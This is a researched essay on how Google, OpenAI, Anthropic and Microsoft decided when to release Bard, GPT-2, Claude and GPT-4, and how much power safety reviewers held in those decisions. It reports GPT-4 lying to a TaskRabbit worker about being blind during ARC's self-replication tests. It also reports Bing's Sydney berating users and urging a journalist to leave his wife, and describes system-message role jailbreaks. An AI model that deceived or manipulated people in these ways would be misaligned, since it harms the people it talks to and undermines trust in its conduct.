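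### How ChatGPT changed Google's priorities

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. By December, senior leaders at Google had declared a "code red", though Pichai and Dean told staff that month that the company had to be conservative. Employees told Bloomberg that the leaders expected the public to forgive flaws in new products if Google called the products "experiments".

Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, met the executives on the Advanced Technology Review Council, a powerful internal body that included research and safety leaders. Jen Gennai, the director of the Responsible Innovation group, also attended. In a recording that the Times reviewed, Gennai told staff that Walker had called releasing AI "the company priority", asked the executives for their concerns, and added, "Let's get in line." Some executives answered that they would maintain safety standards. Gennai's account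 of Walker's words is secondhand, but the recording dates from before the dispute over Bard became public, which makes it some of the best evidence in the case.

Gennai relaxed at least one standard that month. Google scored products in several categories to judge whether they were ready for release. Gennai told the Responsible Innovation group that products still needed 100% in areas such as child safety, but that "80, 85 percent, or something" might be enough on fairness, Google's term for reducing bias. According to Nemade, fairness was one of the two reasons leadership had rejected Meena.

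On 6 February 2023, Google announced Bard, an "experimental" chatbot powered by LaMDA (Fortune, 2023). In the announcement, *An important next step on our AI journey*, Google promised a "bold and responsible" approach and cited its AI Principles.

Employees who tried Bard before the launch were often unimpressed. One wrote that its advice on landing a plane would regularly lead to a crash, and another wrote that its answers about scuba diving would probably cause serious injury or death. In February an employee called Bard "worse than useless" on an internal message board and asked Google not to launch it. Nearly 7,000 people viewed the message, and many agreed that the answers were contradictory or badly wrong.

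Google told the Journal that it often reassesses its conditions for releasing products, but it did not claim that Bard had met its old standard. It said it wanted testers to have Bard, even though the chatbot wasn't perfect, because there was so much excitement about the technology.

### What happened to the reviewers' recommendation

In March 2023, two members of Gennai's group submitted a risk evaluation of Bard. The Times and Bloomberg both reported that the reviewers thought Bard was not ready, but gave different accounts of what Gennai did next.

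| | The New York Times | Bloomberg |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewers' view | Google should block the launch, because Bard was not ready despite its safeguards | Bard was not ready, because it could cause harm |
| What Gennai did | Removed the recommendation and played down the severity of the risks | Overruled the evaluation |
| Source for this | Two people familiar with the process | An unstated number of people familiar with the matter |
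| Gennai's reply | Reviewers were not supposed to advise on whether an experiment should proceed; the edits corrected wrong assumptions and added risks | The decision was not Gennai's alone; Gennai added risks and sent the analysis to senior leaders |

Bloomberg's word "overruled" suggests that Gennai made the decision. The Times' version is more specific and in one respect more serious, because if Gennai deleted the recommendation before passing the document on, the leaders who approved Bard may not have known that the reviewers wanted to stop it.

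Gennai's two replies fit the Times' version fairly well. Gennai told Bloomberg that a group of senior leaders in product, research and business made the decision after receiving the analysis. In the email that the Times quoted, Gennai did not deny removing the recommendation and gave a reason it did not belong in the document. The dispute over the risks is harder to resolve. An editor can add new risks to a list while describing the existing ones as less severe, so both sides may be telling the truth. Comparing the two drafts would settle it, but neither is public.

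Gennai's procedural point has some merit. A company may reasonably ask reviewers to describe the risks and leave the decision to someone who also weighs the benefits. But reviewers who cannot recommend against a launch have less power than ordinary advisers. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, for example, can tell leadership that a model's safeguards are inadequate. Gennai's defence would also be stronger if Google had published a rule, written before the review, that treated experiments differently.

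Fox Business' *Former Google employee* gave a third account in early 2024. In it, an anonymous former senior employee said that expert reviewers had called Bard unsafe and advised Google not to turn it on, and that Gennai edited their responses. Gennai replied that Bard was a preview and that demos did not usually go through these review steps. Google called the allegations old, inaccurate and the view of a single former employee. The Times had two sources for the allegation about the editing, so it did not depend on one person. But the former employee may have been one of those sources, so this account adds little independent support.

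If the newspapers' sources are right, Google launched Bard against the advice of its safety staff and, unusually, the first person to set that advice aside was the head of their own group. The safety team was itself divided, so the case was not simply a contest between that team and the business.

### What the "limited experimental launch" changed

According to Gennai, the senior leaders approved a "limited experimental launch" with further training, stronger guardrails and disclaimers. Google told the Times that it had released Bard as a limited experiment because of its internal debates. The reviewers' objections may have led to some of these conditions, although they did not stop the launch.

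The word "experimental" cannot have been one of them, because Google had used it publicly on 6 February, the month before the reviewers submitted their evaluation. The employees who spoke to Bloomberg said the idea dated from December.

The limit on access is a better candidate for a change prompted by the two reviewers. In February Google said it aimed to release Bard widely in the coming weeks, but on 21 March it opened the chatbot only to some users. This may still have been an ordinary product rollout, and no source connects the narrower launch to the two reviewers in particular.

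It is also unclear which guardrails Google added after the evaluation and which it had already planned. The disclaimers warned users about false answers but did not prevent such answers. In a television interview a month after the launch, Pichai acknowledged that Bard made things up and called this "expected" (Fortune, 2023). Because Bard ran on Google's own computers, the company could at least keep correcting it.

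### Where the power lay

Google launched Bard three years and two months after refusing to offer a demo of Meena. It may have reversed course partly because the product had improved. Google said it had made LaMDA safer and more accurate over the years, and Lemoine, who had little reason to defend the company, agreed that it had spent two years on this work. But Google's standard also changed. In December 2022, Gennai accepted a lower fairness score, only weeks after Ghahramani had publicly argued for restraint.

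ChatGPT also gave Google a reasonable argument for launching Bard. Once millions of people had access to one unreliable chatbot, a second added less danger, and TheWrap suggested that ChatGPT's mistakes would teach users to be sceptical. A careful safety reviewer could accept that argument, but there is no sign that the two who assessed Bard did.

The commercial pressure is easier to document. Nemade was convinced that Google would not have released its chatbot if OpenAI had not forced it to. Lemoine predicted in December 2022 that Google would release LaMDA if ChatGPT became a real threat, but he later told Futurism that OpenAI had not changed Google's course. His prediction fits the events better than his later denial. After the launch, managers told staff to work at "Bard speed", and legal reviews of new features could take a single day, according to The Information. Google was still hurrying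 in 2025, when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro before publishing the model's safety report (Fortune, 2025).

Google's executives appear to have held the power to release a chatbot throughout. While they were wary of launching, concerns about safety and fairness were enough for them to refuse, and an outsider could easily have thought that a review team had the authority to block a launch. Once they wanted to launch, a recommendation from two reviewers did not stop them, and may not have reached them. Staff responsible for the safety of new products told Bloomberg that the company had instructed them not to obstruct generative AI tools or try to kill such projects. Child safety may have been an exception, because Gennai left that threshold at 100%, but no public record shows a reviewer using it to hold Bard back.

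## Holding a model back by leaders' choice: GPT-2 and the first Claude

When Google's Meena team asked for a limited release, it had a recent precedent in OpenAI's text generator GPT-2. OpenAI kept the full version of GPT-2 from the public for almost nine months in 2019. In 2022, Anthropic held back the first version of its chatbot, Claude. Neither company had a safety framework at the time, and no public account of either decision describes a safety team opposing managers who wanted to launch. As far as anyone has shown, the leaders themselves chose to hold the models back. Dario Amodei took part in both decisions, first as one of seven people who signed OpenAI's announcement and then as Anthropic's chief executive.

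### How OpenAI released GPT-2 in four steps

GPT-2 learned to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. It could continue almost any opening a user typed, sometimes coherently for a page or more. OpenAI estimated that about half of GPT-2's attempts on familiar subjects such as Brexit were reasonable. It did worse on technical subjects and occasionally made physical errors, such as describing fires burning under water.

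On 14 February 2019, OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* announced GPT-2 and the decision to withhold the full model. OpenAI feared that people would use it to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages. It published a technical paper and a much smaller model, but not the full model's weights, the training data or the training code. OpenAI called this an experiment and admitted that it was not sure the decision was right. It knew that other researchers could build something equivalent, but hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give the field more time to discuss the consequences.

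In its February announcement, OpenAI mentioned no further stages and promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. It introduced the term "staged release" in May, which MIT Technology Review described as a revision of OpenAI's earlier stance. The sequence below therefore looks more planned than it was.

| Date in 2019 | Largest public version, in parameters | What else OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
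| 14 February | 124 million | Withheld the full model |
| May | 355 million | Shared the two larger versions with selected partners |
| August | 774 million | Published early findings from the partners |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion (the full model) | Released the code and weights |

Parameters are essentially a model's weights, and a model with more of them is usually more capable. OpenAI originally counted 117, 345 and 762 million parameters in the three smaller versions of GPT-2, so those figures appear in older accounts.

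An ordinary product rollout probably doesn't explain these stages, because OpenAI gave its safety reason on the first day and was giving the model away rather than selling it. No planned release date is known, so any delay can only be judged against the custom among AI researchers. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, pointed out the day after the announcement that they were usually very open about sharing trained models.

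It is also unclear who made the final decision. The seven signatories included researchers who had built GPT-2, policy staff, and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever. The post does not mention a recommendation from reviewers or a disagreement about it.

### What OpenAI learned between the steps

OpenAI used the intervals to look for misuse of the versions it had already released, and it recruited four research partners to study the larger ones. Cornell University examined whether people believed the model's text. The Middlebury Institute of International Studies looked at how terrorists and extremists might use the model, and the University of Oregon tested it for bias. The University of Texas at Austin studied how well software could recognise text from versions of the model that had been trained further on a particular subject.

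In August, OpenAI reported that the Cornell researchers had found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from The New York Times. A person had chosen which samples the readers saw, to imitate how a propagandist would work. The 72% figure therefore measures the model together with a human editor, which was probably the more realistic threat.

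Detecting GPT-2's text was also difficult. OpenAI thought that a detector in real use would need to be right 99.9% to 99.99% of the time, but existing methods reached only the low to mid 90s. If a website ran a detector on a million posts written by people, a 5% error rate would wrongly flag 50,000 of them, compared with 1,000 at 99.9% accuracy. Fine-tuning GPT-2 made its text even harder to detect.

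By November OpenAI had also concluded that people could fine-tune GPT-2 for misuse, according to Synced's (2019) summary of its findings. It had seen people discuss using the model for spam and phishing, but had found no strong evidence that anyone was doing so. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not know about every threat.

Most of these findings were arguments against release. In August OpenAI wrote that the research on credibility made it more cautious about releasing language models in general, yet it released the 774-million-parameter version in the same post. It said that a partner's findings, or malicious use of that version, might change its plan to publish the full model, but neither did. OpenAI had listed factors it would weigh, such as how easily people could use each version and how soon others might copy it. It had not specified a result that would stop the next release, so a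 partner who found problems could only try to persuade it.

### Why OpenAI released the full model

By November, withholding GPT-2 protected the public less than it had in February. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated the model, and Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. Other developers then released larger language models. OpenAI wrote in *GPT-2* (2019) that it had still kept to its staged plan to give the field a "test case" of the whole process.

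OpenAI also said that publishing the weights would help people detect the model's output. Detectors learn from examples, and OpenAI had found that they became more accurate and robust when trained on text from larger models, so access to the full GPT-2 helped people build better ones.

OpenAI's restraint influenced other developers for a while. By August, nobody had publicly released a language model as large as the full GPT-2. Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models, had decided against publishing a large version, and researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington had kept back the large versions of their own text generator, Grover. OpenAI said both groups had explicitly adopted an approach like its own. The decision therefore delayed the public release of a model that size by at least six months, though it is hard to say how much safer anyone was by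 then.

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) recommended outside audits during a staged release. It also recommended that a neutral board choose who got early access, because auditors chosen by the developer might worry about losing that access if they published unflattering results. This concern applies to GPT-2, since OpenAI chose its own partners, although those partners did publish unflattering findings.

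Staging also works only if the developer can keep the later versions secure. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) gives the example of the image generator Stable Diffusion, whose developer initially let people use it only on a hosted service. The weights leaked 12 days later. OpenAI, by contrast, chose when to take the last step of GPT-2's release, which it could not reverse.

### Was the caution a publicity stunt?

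Many academics who worked on language were unimpressed in February 2019. Howard reported complaints from them that GPT-2 was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except to generate media hype. The EFF, a digital rights group, left open whether withholding the model was correct but criticised how OpenAI had done it, warning that hinting at dangers without backing them up carried its own risks. After the August release, MIT Technology Review reported that Oren Etzioni, the head of the Allen Institute for AI, questioned the fanfare, even though researchers at his own institute had held back Grover.

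On the other side, The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* argued that fake media had never been so easy to produce, while people relied more than ever on social media for the truth. OpenAI replied that AI researchers would eventually need rules about what to publish, as researchers in biotechnology and computer security already did. It hoped GPT-2 would serve as a case study even if the decision turned out to be wrong.

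The critics were right that OpenAI gained a lot of attention from a model that few people could check. OpenAI showed hand-picked samples in its announcement, though it disclosed this. But a company interested only in publicity had little reason to keep working with partners for months afterwards, or to publish results on how poorly detectors performed. OpenAI had also predicted in its Charter, almost a year before the announcement, that safety and security concerns would reduce what it published. OpenAI was probably sincerely, if mildly, worried and also happy to publicize that worry.

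OpenAI could not learn from its monitoring what would have happened if it had released the full model in February. The lack of strong evidence of misuse by November is often taken to show that the worry was unjustified, but for six of those months the public had only the two smallest versions.

### Anthropic's explanations for withholding Claude

Amodei left OpenAI in late 2020 and founded Anthropic with several colleagues in 2021. By 2022 the company had a capable chatbot that it did not offer to the public. The three main accounts of that decision are Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (8 March 2023), Perrigo's 2024 profile of the company for TIME, and Amodei's interview with the podcaster Nikhil Kamath, which NDTV reported in February 2026.

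| Account | When | Reason | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2023 | Trained the first version in spring 2022 | To use it for safety research | The company ("we") |
| Perrigo, 2024 | Had just finished training it in summer 2022 | To continue internal safety testing and avoid triggering a race | Amodei |
| Amodei, February 2026 | Had an early version in 2022, before ChatGPT | An arms race would leave too little time to build such systems safely | The company ("we") |

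The dates may refer to different versions, since developers often train a model more than once. Perrigo could also have been describing the moment Amodei made the decision, but the statement that training had just finished is hard to reconcile with a model trained in spring. Claude went on sale in March 2023, so Anthropic held it for almost a year counting from spring, or about seven months counting from late summer.

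The three reasons are more alike than they look. In a 2023 passage about not wanting to speed up progress in AI capabilities, Anthropic said it began deploying Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. That condition makes more sense if Anthropic feared starting a race than if it only wanted to keep Claude for research. Amodei said more directly in 2026 that Anthropic could release its own model once another company had set off the arms race.

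Safety testing is the weakest of the three explanations. Anthropic may well have tested Claude for safety, but nobody has described a test that Claude failed in 2022 or had to pass before launch. Anthropic and Amodei both cite a change in what competitors had released. Fear of a race is therefore the best-supported motive, because it explains both the delay and the later decision to release Claude.

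All three accounts rely on people at Anthropic, and the earliest appeared more than three months after ChatGPT's launch, when the company was bringing Claude to market. No document about the decision from 2022 is public. Anthropic also benefited from the story. Perrigo wrote that many people concerned with AI safety saw the decision as a sign that the company put safety ahead of money and acclaim, and that it made Amodei more credible to them than other executives who gave similar warnings.

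None of the accounts credits a safety team with the decision, although a startup of about 50 people may not have had a clear line between its safety staff and its leaders, many of whom had left OpenAI together. The decision shows that Amodei was willing to wait, but it doesn't show that an employee could have made him wait. It also didn't commit the company to holding back later models. In March 2024 Anthropic launched Claude 3, which was by some measures the most capable public model at the time, even though some outsiders had come to believe that the company would never release a model more capable than its rivals' best.

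### Could Anthropic have launched in 2022?

Tom Brown, another co-founder, gave a less flattering account on a Y Combinator podcast, transcribed in InfoCaptor's *Anthropic Co-founder*. He said Anthropic had a version of Claude running in Slack, a workplace chat service, perhaps nine months before ChatGPT came out. The company did not know whether it wanted to launch a product or whether doing so would be good for the world. Brown added that Anthropic could not have launched Claude anyway, because it had not built the computing infrastructure to serve customers.

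This makes it hard to say what the safety concern changed. There was apparently no launch plan to delay, and a startup without enough servers would have had to wait regardless of what its leaders thought about an arms race. But Brown also said that Anthropic had put off building the infrastructure because it was unsure about launching, so the lack of servers was partly a result of that hesitation. Anthropic might have been ready sooner if it had been eager to launch from the start, though nobody has estimated how much sooner.

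Brown's account is useful because it is unflattering to the company. Amodei says Anthropic deliberately turned down an opportunity. Brown says the founders had not thought hard enough about how a product would serve their mission and lacked the means to sell one. Both accounts can be true, especially since people remember a decision as firmer once its consequences are famous.

Anthropic also gave some outsiders access to Claude. Y Combinator, a firm that funds and advises startups, had the chatbot in its Slack. Anthropic's *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI* adds that selected outside researchers had access from 2022, before the commercial launch. In practice this was a restricted release, so people outside the company knew what Claude could do.

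### Did news of Claude speed up ChatGPT?

Commenters on online forums had long suspected that word of Claude reached OpenAI and prompted it to launch ChatGPT. Better evidence appeared only in June 2026, in a Reuters report available as Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI* (2026).

Four people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI heard in mid-November 2022 that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. Chief executive Sam Altman immediately ordered staff to launch a competing product as fast as possible, and OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. One group at OpenAI had already been working on a "super-assistant", and co-founder John Schulman was separately building a chat interface. Officials had at one point considered launching the assistant in March 2023, alongside GPT-4.

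The claim now deserves more weight than a rumour, but it is not settled. All four sources are unnamed, no document from the time is public, and witnesses can be more certain of what Altman ordered than why. March 2023 was only a date OpenAI had considered. If it would otherwise have released ChatGPT then, news of Claude brought the release forward by three to four months.

Amodei said in 2026 that Anthropic had "probably" gained the world a few months by waiting. That depends on what waiting is compared with. If Anthropic had launched Claude in late August 2022 and OpenAI had answered as quickly as it did in November, the race would have begun in September, so waiting gained two or three months. If Anthropic had never built Claude, or had kept it completely secret, the race might not have begun until the following spring. Withholding Claude probably slowed the race compared with launching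 it, but building it may still have started the race early. Anthropic wrote in its 2023 essay that it had to make every effort to prevent safety-motivated research from accelerating the deployment of dangerous technologies, but if Reuters' sources are right, its own research had roughly that effect.

How much Anthropic lost is also uncertain. Perrigo put the cost at "likely" billions of dollars, and Amodei thinks the company probably gave up the lead in consumer AI. Both estimates assume that Claude would have caught on as ChatGPT did, but an underprepared startup might not have managed that. Anthropic made a real sacrifice, but its leaders could not have known how large it might be. Even at OpenAI, where some employees bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, the highest guess was 100,000, according to a press report quoted by Willison (2023). ChatGPT passed a million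 users within five days.

Amodei has compared the choice to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray. Cooperation is especially difficult when neither player can see what the other is doing. OpenAI announced that it was withholding GPT-2, which allowed Hugging Face and the Grover researchers to follow its example. Anthropic held Claude back without saying so publicly. According to Reuters, Altman learned that a rival had a chatbot. Nothing suggests that he would have waited if Anthropic had announced its decision.

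## Adding months of testing: GPT-4

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and launched it on 14 March 2023. In between, it tested the model for dangerous abilities and trained it to refuse harmful requests. The testing changed the model. People often cite these months as an example of an AI company delaying a launch for safety, but no earlier launch date is public, and OpenAI's partner Microsoft gave people access to GPT-4 before OpenAI did.

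| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2022 | OpenAI finishes training GPT-4 and starts recruiting outside testers |
| Late November 2022 | Users in India complain about a chatbot that Microsoft is testing in its search engine, Bing |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT, using an older model |
| 7 February 2023 | Microsoft opens a preview of the new Bing, which runs on an early version of GPT-4 |
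| 10 March 2023 | OpenAI staff try to make the launch version misbehave |
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI launches GPT-4 |

### Six months or eight?

The copy of OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* on the company's website says that OpenAI spent six months on "safety research, risk assessment, and iteration" before the launch. *GPT 4*, a LifeArchitect reference page, quotes the same sentence from OpenAI's paper on the model with "eight months" instead. OpenAI revised the website copy after the launch (it mentions DALL-E 3, a later image generator), so the two figures may come from different drafts.

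OpenAI did not give the day in August when training ended, so the launch came between six and a half and seven and a half months later. A count of eight months is right only if August and March both count as whole months, or if it includes work done before training ended. OpenAI had started some safety work by then, testing snapshots of the unfinished model.

The six-month figure is either rounded down or measures something narrower. In its launch-day post, which Willison quotes, OpenAI wrote that it had spent "6 months iteratively aligning GPT-4" (repeatedly adjusting how the model behaved). If the figure is exact, that work began in mid-September.

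Altman told a Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023 that OpenAI had spent more than six months evaluating GPT-4 before its release, which is true whichever day in August training ended. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman calls for increased AI regulation in Senate hearing* (2023) instead reported that the company had "delayed" the release by more than six months. That would be true only if OpenAI could have launched GPT-4 as soon as training ended, and would have done so without the evaluation.

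### What the outside testers found

OpenAI recruited more than 50 outside experts, in fields including chemistry, biological and nuclear risks, cybersecurity, disinformation, law and healthcare. The experts tried an early version, GPT-4-early, which followed instructions but had minimal safeguards, and later versions with safeguards still in development. The public never saw these versions. *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2023) pointed out that most of the experts who had posted their own experiments with ChatGPT were using a public version with safety features.

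The testers asked GPT-4 and ordinary search engines the same questions about weapons. GPT-4 sometimes saved them several hours of research without losing accuracy. It could modify known biochemical compounds, including harmful ones, but the testers could not get it to design new compounds. Its answers, especially long ones, were often too vague or inaccurate to use.

In a more worrying experiment, a chemist testing GPT-4 connected it to a literature search, chemistry software and a supplier's catalogue, then asked for a substitute for a leukaemia drug. The system found chemicals that were for sale, and the chemist ordered one. The supplier required a university or laboratory address, but the package arrived at the chemist's home. The drug was harmless, but OpenAI warned that someone could use the same method to look for alternatives to dangerous compounds.

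The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself to new servers and acquire resources without human help. It placed the model in a program that let it run code, reason in writing and delegate tasks to copies of itself. In one test, GPT-4 messaged a worker on the errands website TaskRabbit to get a CAPTCHA solved. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment. Overall, ARC found the model ineffective at replicating itself.

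ARC could not fine-tune GPT-4 and never received the final version, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving some problems. OpenAI wrote that ARC would need to do its own fine-tuning and test the final version before anyone could reliably judge whether the launched model had the abilities ARC was testing for. After more than six months of testing, OpenAI launched GPT-4 before ARC had done this work, though ARC's early results gave little sign of immediate danger.

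OpenAI's staff ran adversarial tests on the launch version on 10 March, four days before the release. They had already tested similar versions, but if they had found a serious new fault in this one, they would have had little time to fix it without delaying the launch.

### How OpenAI trained GPT-4 to refuse

OpenAI first paid people to write good answers, which GPT-4 learned to imitate. People then ranked several answers to the same request, and OpenAI trained a second model to predict those rankings. GPT-4 learned to produce answers that the second model scored highly. This training made GPT-4 much safer, but it could still misbehave where OpenAI's instructions to the rankers had been vague. It also refused some harmless requests.

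To correct this, OpenAI used GPT-4 itself to grade answers. The grader followed written rules to sort each answer into a category, such as a proper refusal, an evasive refusal, prohibited content or a safe answer. OpenAI then rewarded the model for refusing harmful requests and for answering safe ones. Some of these requests came from the testers who had been trying to break the model. This is the clearest documented way the testers changed what OpenAI launched.

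The card includes side-by-side answers from GPT-4-early and the launch version. In the main set, GPT-4-early gave harmful answers to all seven requests, including requests for places to buy an unlicensed gun and for a money-laundering plan. The launch version refused six, but it wrote an antisemitic statement when asked for one that Twitter would not remove. OpenAI acknowledged that it had picked the examples, so they illustrate the improvement but don't measure its size.

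The card also has measurements, but most of them compare GPT-4 with GPT-3.5, the older family of models behind the first ChatGPT.

| Measure | GPT-4 at launch | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Answers requests for prohibited content | 82% less often | GPT-3.5 |
| Follows OpenAI's policies on sensitive requests, such as medical advice | 29% more often | GPT-3.5 |
| Produces toxic text on a public set of test prompts | 0.73% of the time | GPT-3.5, at 6.48% |
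| Avoids inventing facts about the world | Scores 19 percentage points higher | GPT-3.5 |
| Avoids adding invented facts to a text it was given | Scores 29 percentage points higher | GPT-3.5 |
| Answers trick questions truthfully | About 60% of the time | An earlier version, at 30% |

Only the last row is a before-and-after comparison, and it concerns truthfulness rather than dangerous requests. The other rows compare GPT-4 with GPT-3.5, which is useful for choosing between the two products but is weak evidence of what the extra months achieved, because GPT-4 without its safeguards could have been better or worse than GPT-3.5 on each measure.

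Some of the safeguards were also easy to get around. OpenAI described them as "limited" and sometimes "brittle". One of the most effective attacks was to give the model a harmful role in the system message, which contains the developer's standing instructions. OpenAI knew this when it launched GPT-4, and relied partly on monitoring and account bans to deal with misuse.

### Was the launch late?

OpenAI has not published a launch date for GPT-4 that it later abandoned. It wrote in the GPT-4 system card that it had been working on its "deployment plan" since early August, but did not say when it had planned to release the model.

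According to Reuters' sources, OpenAI had once considered launching GPT-4 and an assistant together in March 2023, which is the best clue to when it planned to release the model. If that was the target before ChatGPT came out, GPT-4 arrived on schedule, and the schedule already included the months of testing. OpenAI may also have had an earlier target.

Even a company with no interest in safety would have needed to do some of the work. In its launch-day post, OpenAI credited lessons from ChatGPT as well as from its testers, and reported improvements in accuracy and in how well users could direct the model, both of which customers want. But GPT-4-early could already follow instructions, so a company willing to sell a model that helped people find illegal guns could have launched sooner, though it is unclear how much sooner.

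The evidence that safety testing changed GPT-4 is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it changed the launch date. The GPT-4 system card does not identify who approved the schedule or describe safety staff asking for time that managers did not want to give. Somebody at OpenAI presumably had to argue for months of testing when the company planned the release, and that person may have had real influence. But if they made that argument before a launch date was set, the record would look the same as it does now.

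### The forecast that a longer delay would help

OpenAI also took the six months because it worried that launching GPT-4 would speed up competition, lower safety standards across the industry and spread bad practices. This concern, which it called "acceleration risk", had little to do with what the testers found.

OpenAI recruited forecasters with good records in forecasting competitions to predict how changes to the timing, publicity and commercial terms of the launch would affect measurable signs of acceleration. The changes they expected to reduce acceleration included delaying GPT-4 by a further six months and publicising it more quietly than GPT-3, its 2020 predecessor.

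OpenAI had considered a risk and obtained a forecast that waiting would reduce it. OpenAI still did not wait the further six months, which would have moved the launch to about September 2023. This was not quite an override, because the forecasters predicted what a delay would do, and the card contains no recommendation to delay from them or from a safety team.

The company did not publish how large an effect the forecasters expected, so it is hard to judge whether this was reasonable. It said that its methods for forecasting acceleration were experimental, and that recent launches had shown quiet publicity had limited effect when people could easily try a striking new ability themselves. It gave no specific reason for rejecting the longer delay, but described the launch in general as a balance between reducing risk, allowing useful applications and learning from how people used the model.

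Competition may have been one reason OpenAI didn't wait until September to release GPT-4. Google opened Bard to some users a week after GPT-4's launch, and Anthropic began selling Claude the same month. Waiting would have given both companies half a year to win customers before GPT-4 came out. The delay might also have slowed the race less than the forecasters hoped if those companies had carried on regardless.

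OpenAI's concern about a race is also hard to reconcile with its launch of ChatGPT in November, about halfway through the wait. Google declared a "code red" within weeks. Holding GPT-4 back may have kept the most capable model out of the race for a while, but OpenAI had already started that race by releasing a weaker one.

### Bing had GPT-4 first

On the day OpenAI launched GPT-4, Microsoft confirmed in a blog post quoted by Fortune that the preview of its new Bing chatbot had been running on an early version of the model for five weeks.

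Members of the public were therefore using GPT-4 within about six months of the end of training, before OpenAI had launched it. The preview was limited at first, and it used an earlier version than the one OpenAI finally considered ready.

Microsoft's Bing chatbot insisted on false statements and berated users. In a conversation with Kevin Roose of The New York Times, it called itself Sydney, Microsoft's internal code name for it, and tried to persuade him to leave his wife.

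According to the Wall Street Journal report summarised in Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*, OpenAI warned Microsoft about the risks of launching a search chatbot based on the unreleased GPT-4, but Microsoft went ahead. Although OpenAI had developed the model, on this account it could only advise Microsoft about when to release it, much as a safety team advises a chief executive.

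Microsoft gives a different account of its caution. Its president, Brad Smith, wrote that researchers, policy experts and engineers had studied the possible harms together and developed ways to reduce them. Microsoft later said that a joint review body had approved the technology. That may well be true, since a body with members from both companies could approve a launch that other people at OpenAI thought premature. Neither company has published the approval, so it is unclear whether the reviewers knew about OpenAI's warning or attached any conditions.

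### The test in India

In 2022, Microsoft tested GPT-4 on people in India without first getting approval from the joint Deployment Safety Board. The company denied this when the allegation became public, then confirmed it.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI from 2022 until April 2024, made the allegation in a June 2024 New York Times article, republished by the NZ Herald. He said that Microsoft had quietly tested a new version of Bing in India, and that some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4. Others had told him that the board had not approved the test. He said the board learned of the test from reports of Bing behaving strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from launching it more widely.

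Kokotajlo refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI, although he believed that refusing could cost him shares worth about $1.7 million. This is good evidence that he was sincere, but he was passing on what colleagues had told him, which makes him a weaker witness than someone who sat on the board.

The second source is Helen Toner, who was then on OpenAI's board. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises her account from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey. In winter 2022, Altman told the board that the joint safety committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that the committee had approved only one. According to the summary, the directors also did not hear from Altman about Microsoft's Indian test of GPT-4, which the committee had not approved.

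Toner was well placed to know what Altman had told the directors, but less so to know which model Microsoft was running in India. She may have learned that from the same people who told Kokotajlo. She also voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023, so she has an interest in how people judge his honesty.

### Microsoft's explanations

Microsoft tested a chatbot in India. In February 2023, Semafor found complaints about it on a Microsoft forum. The chatbot had told one user that she was "irrelevant and doomed", and another user wrote that the company should either fix it completely or remove it. Futurism dated the complaints to late November 2022, more than two months before the new Bing launched. At first it was unclear which model Microsoft had been testing.

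Microsoft's account has not stayed the same:

- In February 2023 Mikhail Parakhin, the executive in charge of Bing, wrote that Sydney had been running in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". He later acknowledged that his team had missed some cases.
- The same month, a spokesperson told Semafor that Microsoft had been testing a chat feature in India since late 2020, based on "earlier models". The spokesperson did not identify the models.
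- In June 2024 another spokesperson, Frank Shaw, told The New York Times that the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor to the Deployment Safety Board had approved it.
- After the article appeared, Microsoft reversed Shaw's denial. It confirmed that Bing had run small tests in India with an early version of the model that became GPT-4, and that the safety board had not reviewed them beforehand.

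Microsoft's confirmation shows that Kokotajlo and Toner were right on the main point. It also makes the February 2023 statement look evasive, because the phrase "earlier models" technically covers an early version of GPT-4 but did not tell readers that Microsoft had tested OpenAI's unreleased model on the public.

The confirmation does not cover Kokotajlo's claim that the board heard about the strange behaviour and did nothing, which still rests on his account. Microsoft also has not published the details of the tests, such as whether GPT-4 wrote the replies that users complained about. Those replies were hostile in much the same way as Bing's in February, but older chatbots could also be abusive.

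Shaw's denial worked at first. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, written that June, called the Indian test Kokotajlo's "sole specific complaint" in the Times article and noted that Microsoft denied it. The newsletter warned readers hoping for dramatic allegations that they would probably be disappointed. Microsoft's denial was wrong, but the board's decisions had not been published, so a journalist could do little more than set Kokotajlo's word against the company's.

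### What a partner can bypass

The Indian test exposed a basic weakness in the joint board, which could review only what the companies brought to it. Microsoft already had the model, and nothing in either account suggests that the board could cut off Microsoft's access or even see what it was running. The board had not reviewed the test and reportedly learned of it because the chatbot upset people.

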